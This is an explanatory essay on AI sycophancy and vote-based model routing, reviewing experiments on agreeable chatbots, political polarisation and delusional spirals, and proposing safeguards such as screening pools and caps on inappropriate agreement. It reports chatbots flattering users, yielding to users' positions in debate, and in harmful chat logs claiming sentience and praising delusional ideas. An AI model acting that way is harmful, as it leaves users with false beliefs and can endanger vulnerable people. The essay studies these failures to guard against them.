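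An adviser's agreement is evidence for a belief only if the adviser might have disagreed. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot will probably agree whether someone suggests that films are getting longer or shorter.

Suppose Ana thinks her café has a 60% chance of surviving. She assumes that a model encourages 80% of people whose cafés would survive and 30% of those whose cafés would fail. By Bayes' rule, an encouraging answer should raise her estimate to

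(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80

If she treats a second encouraging answer as independent of the first, her estimate rises to 0.91. But if the model encourages everybody, its answers contain no information and her estimate should stay at 0.60. She can reason correctly and still become overconfident because she is wrong about how the model behaves.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one. A personal router would make the mistake harder to avoid. Even if Ana knows that chatbots readily agree with people, she may not know that the router has picked an unusually agreeable one because she liked its earlier answers.

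### Political views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). According to Tech Policy Press's *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated how strongly they supported a policy, such as gun control, and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions.

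Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the effect on political views, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. A model could therefore be pleasant to talk to without selecting its facts to suit the user.

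Participants consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones, and considered the agreeable ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. If people vote this way, a personal router could sort them by political outlook without anybody intending it. A supporter and an opponent of gun control would each vote for the chatbot that seemed fair and end up with the one that presented their own side's facts. This sorting would require models that reliably lean different ways, not just models that agree with whoever is asking.

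The experiments mostly show what chatbots do when researchers tell them to take a side. According to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in one of these experiments.

### Agreeable advice that corrects people

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the main evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice must entrench people's views. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One behaved much like ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

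Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. A chatbot that entrenched people's views would widen that gap.

| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that favoured the user's leaning | Gap in final choices (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | about 1.00 |

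The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. A likely reason is that the 38% of its arguments that did not favour the user's side included points people had overlooked. It also made people more accurate on questions with right answers. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it would have been without advice, so sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit but did not make people more extreme.

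Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that an agreeable chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Participants also liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues made a different comparison, and found that people preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that condemned them. Participants here did not want an already agreeable chatbot to agree even more. Approval may therefore rise with agreeableness up to a point and then level off. If so, the earlier example of models P and Q, in which approval kept rising with agreeableness, overstates how far a typical user's votes push a router towards agreement. A personal router would still find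 any minority of users who want more agreement.

Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves the user's identity or ego, which a tax calculation rarely does. Whether Ana is right to call her partner a coward is closer to the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study than to most of these 30 tasks.

### Chatbots that disagree

Other experiments have used chatbots to weaken false or hostile beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2024 paper in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes asking a chatbot about immigration while it played a typical supporter of the other party. A control group debated cats and dogs with a chatbot.

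Choosing models by user votes may exclude chatbots that challenge users' views. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted the chatbot that opposed their views less than they trusted the others and thought it communicated worse, but it changed their opinions the most. A router trained on their ratings would probably stop choosing that chatbot.

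The same paper contrasts this result with research on social media, where seeing opposing political views can increase polarisation. A chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons, which a hostile post in a feed doesn't do. Findings about feeds may therefore be a poor guide to conversations with chatbots, whether those findings make echo chambers look more or less dangerous.

A model may also lose fewer votes if it disagrees politely. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that supported either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. People were less likely to notice the disagreement when the chatbot supported their own party, and the paper suggests that the chatbot's respectful tone may be one reason.

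A chatbot that disagrees with a user at first may not keep disagreeing. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement by a language model, some debated an ordinary chatbot, and others debated a chatbot that had information about them. The researchers recorded the positions of both the person and the model before and after.

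People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbot's shifted substantially towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information. Each side was most likely to change position in exchanges where the participant told a personal story. Kelley and Riedl had found the same weakness in one model tested against simulated opponents.

An agreeable model can do harm without changing anyone's mind. If Ana wrongly believes that most new cafés survive, and the model stops disagreeing when she mentions her aunt's successful bakery, she keeps a false belief that a steadier model might have corrected. A test of whether users' views have become more extreme would not detect this harm, because detecting it requires comparing the model's answer with the one she could have had.

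### Three weeks of advice

Most of these studies measured people right after one conversation. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The team randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly something unwise they had done or were considering. All three chatbots used GPT-4o. For the neutral one, a second step removed any approving language from its answers.

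Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not make people significantly more certain of their views, less humble about what they knew or more likely to rate themselves above average. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore have come from their disapproving chatbot. But the two teams asked different questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether people's beliefs were accurate.

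The sycophantic chatbot affected how people saw their relationships. By the end, its users were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not use them to personalise its answers.

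The team then let another 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

This is close to the choice a router would make for them. A service with one ranking would give all 500 people the sycophantic chatbot, because it is the most popular. A service that followed each person's choice would give it to 273 of them. As can happen with P and Q, personal routing would reduce total sycophancy but concentrate it among the people who wanted it. Each choice followed only three exchanges with each chatbot, so some people might have chosen differently after a month.

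### Severe cases

Averages are a poor guide to the experiences of the people who have suffered most. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied logs containing 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who considered, or whose families considered, their experience with chatbots psychologically harmful. Some users had come to believe they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that their chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

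The team had a language model label every message and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas had historic importance. In 21% of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. After a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

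These figures can't show how often such spirals happen or what causes them. The users volunteered, many came from a support group, and the team excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Romantic messages might prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed might both write such messages and keep talking. Where the team knew the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. The labels are also imperfect, since the language model's labels matched the human majority in 78% of the cases checked.

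The logs do show how a spiral unfolds, and they suggest that votes would be a poor way to detect one. Someone who believes that a chatbot has helped them make a great discovery has no reason to give it a thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of this in thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI had a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those in which the AI had distorted users' value judgements or actions had a much lower share.

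People can penalise a harm they notice, but people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate answer. Still, a personal router that relied on such ratings could count some of its worst results as successes.

### What a long trial would have to measure

A trial of personal routing would need to track more than approval. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for AI models that serve long-term well-being, argues that single-session ratings miss harms that build up slowly. It proposes measuring later outcomes, including regret, progress towards goals, the accuracy of people's beliefs and the state of their relationships.

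Researchers could isolate the effect of routing by randomly assigning people to one of two routers that choose from the same models. One router would learn from each person's votes and the other from everybody's, and neither would give the models a user profile. A third group without AI would show whether either router was better than no advice.

The trial would have to last much longer than three weeks. At Arena's usual rate of voting, the 12 conversations in Ibrahim and colleagues' study would give a router one or two votes per person, too few to personalise anything. At four conversations a week, collecting 25 votes would take about a year. Asking for a vote after every conversation would shorten that to six or seven weeks, and the researchers could start to observe the effects of a personalised router only after that.

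Before the trial, participants would answer factual questions related to their own plans and state how confident they were. Ana might estimate how many new cafés close within three years. The researchers would ask the same questions again months later. Greater confidence would count as harm only when the answer was wrong, because people who were right may have good reason to become more confident. The researchers would also need to record how often each person's models inappropriately agreed with them. Otherwise, a finding of no harm could mean only that the two routers had chosen similar models.

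The average could hide opposite effects on Ana and Ben, so the researchers would need to analyze the results for people who reward agreement separately. To identify these people fairly, they would have to collect some votes from everyone before assigning the routers, because later votes would reflect the models that each router had chosen.

Such a trial would also have to be large. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found was 0.2 standard deviations, and they had compared a deliberately sycophantic chatbot with a deliberately neutral one. Two routers choosing from the same pool would differ less. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is

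people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

This gives about 390 people per group when d is 0.2 and about 6,300 when d is 0.05. In the three-week study, about 16% of the people with chatbots did not finish all 12 conversations, and a longer trial would probably lose more people.

Even 6,300 people per group would be too few to study the rarest harms. If one user in 10,000 developed a severe delusion, each group would probably include one case or none. Researchers would need records from services with millions of users to find such cases. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. Reports involving a personal router would also need to list the models it had chosen for the person and the votes that led to each choice.

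## Combining personal choice with a shared standard

A trial of personal routing would take years, and operators have to decide before it ends what a person's votes may change. Few people object to votes changing an answer's tone, but people disagree about whether votes may change its content. For example, they disagree about whether Ana's preference for encouragement may affect whether she is told how many new cafés fail.

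### What counts as taste

Researchers who favour personalisation start from the fact that people want different things. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question. Even one person's preferences can change with the occasion. The survey therefore defines the goal separately for each user u:

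best model for u = the model with the highest average r(x, y, u)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y, u) measures how well the answer satisfies user u. On this view, a service that gives Ben the crowd's favourite model makes him put up with other people's taste for no good reason. The formula has no separate term for truth, so accuracy raises an answer's score only if it makes the user more satisfied.

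Others hold that accuracy and safety are not matters of taste. The share of cafés that close within three years is the same whether Ana or Ben asks. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, makes a similar case about ethics in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She accepts that people disagree, but sees "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". For example, people dislike being manipulated, and they like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. She considers it caring to tell someone something hard to hear, as long as it isn't harsh.

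Anderson and colleagues add that the user is not the only person affected. A system that counts only Ana's satisfaction ignores her partner, whose savings may also be at stake.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk and colleagues, proposes a compromise with three tiers. Governments set the outer limits, the organisations that provide AI models set narrower ones, and users personalise the models within both sets of limits. Kirk and colleagues wrote before personalised chatbots were common, but they expected demand to grow and wanted to keep policy from lagging behind.

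Under all three positions, Ana could have a warm answer, but her votes could not remove a warning about a dangerous drug. The hard cases arise when a person would rather not hear something true and relevant. Ana might knowingly ask for a pep talk without statistics, or a router might infer from her votes that she likes answers without them. A service could respect her request and still refuse to act on the inference.

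### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI's Model Spec makes a distinction of this kind. The October 27, 2025 version gives each rule one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | What can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Not encouraging users to become isolated |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on a user's age |
| Developer | A company building on the model | Restrictions in that company's app |
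| User | An explicit instruction | Honesty, avoiding sycophancy |
| Guideline | Context, including a user's history | Tone, swearing, expressing uncertainty |

The rule against sycophancy is at the user level, so Ana can override it by explicitly asking for nothing but praise. OpenAI promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override a rule above the guideline level, so ChatGPT should not start to flatter her merely because she has liked flattery before. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness should not "quietly drift based on vibes". Requiring an explicit instruction ensures that the user knows about the change.

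The rule allows for tact. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a fast-food meal. A good answer praises the unexpected detail but also mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern, because praise alone would break the rule.

The Model Spec's rule about expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so if Ana's history shows that she likes confident answers, a model could follow the Spec and still sound surer about her café than it should. The honesty rule limits this because it forbids deliberately leaving out information that would materially change her understanding, and the failure rate probably would.

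OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since that version. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI mentions no change to the five levels in its notes on either update.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude sets a few "hard constraints" on high-stakes behaviour that no user can change. Otherwise, Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons so that Claude can apply broad principles to new situations, including when deciding how far to adapt to a particular person. Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in unforeseen situations. A router's operator may care most about testing, since it has to compare models from several companies.

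These documents describe how models should behave, but a router is a separate program. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and that its models don't yet follow the document fully. Suppose two models are both instructed to avoid sycophancy, and one follows the instructions less well. A router that learned from Ana's votes could send her to that one. She would then get more flattery without asking for it, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent. The operator therefore needs limits on the router as well.

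### A leaderboard that represents minorities

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, proposes changing the shared ranking itself to respect differences in taste. In its example, 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry model puts A first and F last. If people try the top three models to find one they like, the 40% will see only the three they like least. Replacing C with F would put everybody's favourite in the top three.

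The vote totals for each pair of models don't show this problem. Haghtalab and colleagues construct another population of ten equal-sized groups in which every pair of models gets the same 60% to 40% split. In that population, each person's favourite is A, B or C, so the usual top three serves everybody well. The Bradley-Terry model produces the same ranking for both populations because it ignores which votes came from the same person.

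To rule out the bad case, the team uses a condition called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every excluded model x,

share of users who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

In the example, 40% of users prefer F to all of A, B and C. That is more than one third, so the top three is unstable. A top two of A and B is stable, because 40% is less than one half. A top one is always stable, because no share can exceed 100%. The condition is therefore useful to people who choose from a shortlist, but not to a service that sends everybody to the first model on the list.

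The team's method fills the shortlist in rounds. With 16 places, it gives about eight to models that suit a large share of users, about four to models for the users it has not yet satisfied, and so on. A user counts as satisfied if the best of the newly chosen models compares well enough with the best in other possible shortlists. Each round cuts the share of unsatisfied users to about a quarter of what it was or less, while the number of new places only halves, so there are more places per remaining user.

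Haghtalab and colleagues proved that, with a shortlist of k models, no more than about 16/k of users will prefer any one excluded model to the whole shortlist. This guarantee is weak for short lists. With 20 places, 80% of users could still prefer an excluded model, and with 16 or fewer the guarantee rules out nothing. The guarantee for a complete ranking is about four times weaker, so it rules out nothing for the first 64 places. In the team's simulations, the method did much better than the proof guarantees and met the original 1/k condition.

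For the test based on Arena, the team took the 20 highest-ranked models in a set of about 140,000 votes and calculated a ranking of them for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated users whose rankings varied around these category rankings. When the variation was small, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five were unstable. With somewhat more variation, only the top five was unstable, and with a great deal of variation, every Bradley-Terry list was stable. Two versions of the new method were stable for lists of every length.

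The simulated users differed mainly in what they asked about, which prompt-based routing can already take into account. The test provides no evidence about how much real people disagree on the same question. The method also assumes that each person has one fixed ranking and always votes by it.

Arena could not apply the method to its existing votes, because the method must select which models each person compares. The number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly in proportion to k. Collecting even ten votes from one person would take about 85 conversations at Arena's usual voting rate.

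If every taste received a fair share of places, a taste for flattery would too. If more than a fifth of users preferred a sycophantic model to all of the top five, local stability would require changing the top five, most obviously by adding that model. To represent different styles without rewarding sycophancy, an operator would have to remove sycophantic models before ranking the rest.

### Small portfolios and rankings for groups

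An operator could also offer a small set of models chosen to suit different people. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues develop this idea in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, using about 89,000 Arena votes that picked a winner, covering 52 models. They first fitted 389 separate rankings, each to a group of votes, such as those on Italian prompts, coding prompts or Italian coding prompts.

A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. The simplest version of the method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most of the remaining votes until it reaches a target. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the single overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. A set of six AI models chosen by a related method covered twice as many votes as the overall top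 six.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Any ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote, since one of them always puts the winner ahead. But that pair would not help a router, which must select the ranking that applies to Ana in advance. The data also don't identify voters, so nobody can check whether all of one person's votes fit the same ranking.

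Still, a small pool would make vote-based routing easier. Six models form only 15 pairs, and with 25 votes Ana would judge each model about eight times. If the pool were varied enough to include a model she liked, a router might need far fewer votes to find it.

Moondra and colleagues' group rankings could also help people who have never voted. Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but last of 52 for prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Someone who writes in Arabic could benefit from knowing that. The model may simply answer less well in those languages, in which case the ranking reflects quality rather than taste. Xie and colleagues also suggest grouping similar users to make up for how little feedback most people give.

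The small groups are unreliable, though. The team fitted rankings to as few as 50 votes and judged each one by how well it predicted those same votes. A ranking with up to 52 adjustable scores can fit 50 votes closely even if the voters have nothing in common. Scores were more widely spread in groups formed by language than in random groups, which is some evidence of real agreement if the groups were about the same size. In the votes on Italian creative writing, models were compared within each of two pairs but never across the pairs, and the method still ranked all four.

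Grouping by language is also safer than grouping by opinion. A leaderboard for each political party would probably favour models that flatter that party's supporters, since people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered agreeable chatbots unbiased.

### Screening the pool

One simple safeguard is to let the router choose only among models that meet a minimum standard on accuracy and sycophancy. Limiting inappropriate agreement to 5% of responses would exclude the worst of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. However Ana voted, her choice among the remaining models would then change her rate of inappropriate agreement by less than five points on similar messages.

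A small test can catch bad models. If a model's true failure rate is 5%, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 test messages without a failure. The operator would have to repeat the test after every update, because an update can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, made GPT-4o sycophantic. The operator would also have to test the version that users will get, since Meta once sent Arena a specially customised model.

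Choosing the test is harder, because benchmarks give different results about which models are sycophantic. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one candidate, a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. The set covers as many of the rules as possible with a small number of examples, so it is useful for finding rules that a model tends to break. But a few examples per rule can't show that a model breaks a given rule less than 5% of the time.

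### Votes for style, tests for facts

Screening sets one standard for the whole pool, but a router can also apply a standard to each kind of question. Suppose three models answer 92%, 91% and 80% of tax questions correctly. The router could exclude any model more than two percentage points below the best and let Ana's votes decide between the remaining two. She would get the style she prefers and lose at most one point of accuracy.

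Combining personal choice with a shared standard works only if style and substance can vary separately. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues on tone, and by Okite and colleagues on adapting a finished answer, suggest that they can, though neither team tested a router.

Ana's ordinary votes mix her taste in tone with her judgment of the facts and advice. A service could measure her taste in tone separately by occasionally showing her two versions of an answer that differ only in tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers in this way to study bias. A warmth setting, like ChatGPT's, avoids the problem by letting her choose directly.

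Factual tests can show whether a model gives the right failure rate for new cafés, but not how much weight Ana should give that rate.

### When to set a person's preferences aside

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement from about 22% to 29%. A service might therefore withhold the profile whenever a message needs correction, but it would have to recognise such messages. If it recognised 80% of them and the two rates stayed the same, the overall rate of inappropriate agreement would be 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 29%, or about 23%. This would remove most of the sycophancy the profile adds, but none of what the models show without it.

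Withholding the profile can also do harm. If it records that Ana has only three months' savings, a model needs that fact to warn her properly. A better rule might be to remove Ana's opinions and her liking for encouragement but keep facts about her situation. Those facts may still sway the model, since demographic details alone did so in Kelley and Riedl's debates.

For certain messages, a vote-based router could ignore the user's votes and use the model that does best on a shared test, much as ChatGPT switched models for people in acute distress.

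### Asking again later

Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward models for later outcomes as well as instant approval, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell which answers led to an outcome, a problem machine learning researchers call credit assignment. Feedback also becomes scarcer and noisier as the delay grows. If Ana's café closes after a year, dozens of answers may have contributed, and some of them may have been good advice.

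Later judgements would also be too rare to personalise a router. If a service asked about one conversation in ten a month afterwards, and 30% of people replied, Ana would give about one later judgement for every 33 conversations. But the operator would collect 3,000 judgements for every 100,000 conversations with a model, enough to estimate to within about two percentage points the share of people who regret following its advice. The operator could use these pooled results as part of the shared standard and use instant votes only to personalise style.

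People who reply may differ from those who don't. Some harms would also remain hidden, because people who adopt a false belief may not find out within a month that it is wrong.

### Seeing and switching off personalisation

Users who know that a router has picked a model that tends to agree with them can give its agreement less weight. A service could therefore show which model answered, tell the user that the choice was based on their past votes, and offer an answer from the model it would have chosen for everybody.

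A notice alone may do little, since telling people that an answer came from an AI did not reduce its influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A notice about routing would be more specific because it would explain why this model agrees with Ana, but operators should test whether it works before relying on it.

Anderson and colleagues would go further and let users pick a role for the model. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The model would have to briefly explain any objection, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to offer at least one optional mode designed for long-term well-being. They warn that people may resist heavy-handed guidance or stop using the service.

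An optional mode avoids paternalism, but the people who would benefit most may never turn it on, as the popularity of the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study suggests. Ben might well choose the coach, while Ana might stay with a model that encourages her.

### A cap on inappropriate agreement

An operator could also keep agreeable models in the pool but limit how often the router uses them. The router would seek as much approval as possible, as it does when routing within a cost limit, but with this limit in place of the one on cost:

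Σ π(m) × h(m) ≤ H

Here π(m) is the share of prompts that the router sends to model m, h(m) is that model's inappropriate agreement rate, and H is the cap.

The following numbers are only an illustration. A firm model has an inappropriate agreement rate of 2%, an agreeable model has a rate of 12%, and the cap H is 5%. For simplicity, every prompt contains a claim that warrants correction. If the agreeable model gets a share x of the prompts, the cap requires

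12x + 2(1 − x) ≤ 5

so x can be at most 0.3. The agreeable model may answer no more than 30% of prompts.

Whether this protects Ana depends on how the operator calculates the average. Suppose 30% of users are like her and approve of 80% of the agreeable model's answers and 70% of the firm model's. The rest are like Ben and prefer the firm model.

| How the operator applies the 5% limit | Ana's rate | Ben's rate | Average rate | Answers Ana approves of |
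|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the average over all users | 12% | 2% | 5% | 80% |
| To each user's own average | 5% | 2% | 2.9% | 73% |
| To every model in the pool | 2% | 2% | 2% | 70% |

If the cap applies to the average over all users, the router can send every one of Ana's prompts to the agreeable model, because Ben's low rate offsets her high one. The service then meets its cap exactly, but Ana gets no protection. Her votes make this outcome likely, since the router gains the most approval by giving the agreeable model to the people who like it best. A cap on each person's own average prevents this. Excluding the agreeable model protects Ana most but lowers her approval by ten percentage points.

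Even a cap for each user can fail if the operator measures how often each model endorses faulty claims across all subjects. Suppose one prompt in five is about a moral question. The agreeable model endorses 40% of faulty claims on those prompts and 5% on the rest, which averages 12%. The router sends Ana's moral questions to this model and her other prompts to the firm model, whose rate is 2% on every subject. The operator would calculate her rate as 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2%, or 4%, which is within the cap. Her actual rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2%, or 9.6%.

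A router might well produce this pattern, because Arena's voters especially favored agreement when they made invalid moral claims. To prevent it, the operator would have to measure each model on each kind of question and give more weight to serious mistakes. In a plain average, agreeing that Ana should stop taking her medicine counts the same as agreeing that her logo is original.

### Who would set the minimum

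The operator of a router is the obvious candidate to enforce a minimum standard, since it alone controls which models are in the pool. But it profits from users' approval, and a strict minimum reduces that approval somewhat. Arena would have a further conflict of interest, because it sells evaluations to the companies whose models it would be screening.

Model developers already publish their own standards, but these differ, and each applies only to the developer's own models. OpenAI says dozens of its staff have contributed text to the Model Spec and that it has changed the document in response to public feedback. OpenAI's staff still make the final decision about what it contains. OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs a model should make, because people disagree about values. If that is right, somebody will still have to choose the standard even as models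 become more capable.

Governments could set a minimum standard for every service, as in the outer tier that Kirk and colleagues suggest. That makes most sense for serious physical harm and for facts that can be tested. It is riskier for contested subjects, because a government that decides which claims warrant correction could require models to correct its critics. Independent testers could check whether a service meets its published minimum, but somebody would still have to decide how high to set it.

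The choice is hardest for questions like whether Ana's partner is a coward for asking about their savings. A 5% limit on failures has no clear meaning until somebody decides which answers fail, and a panel of judges might split evenly. An operator could avoid ruling on the quarrel by requiring every model in the pool to mention, at a minimum, that the partner may have had a good reason to ask. Ana's votes could then determine how gently the model says so.
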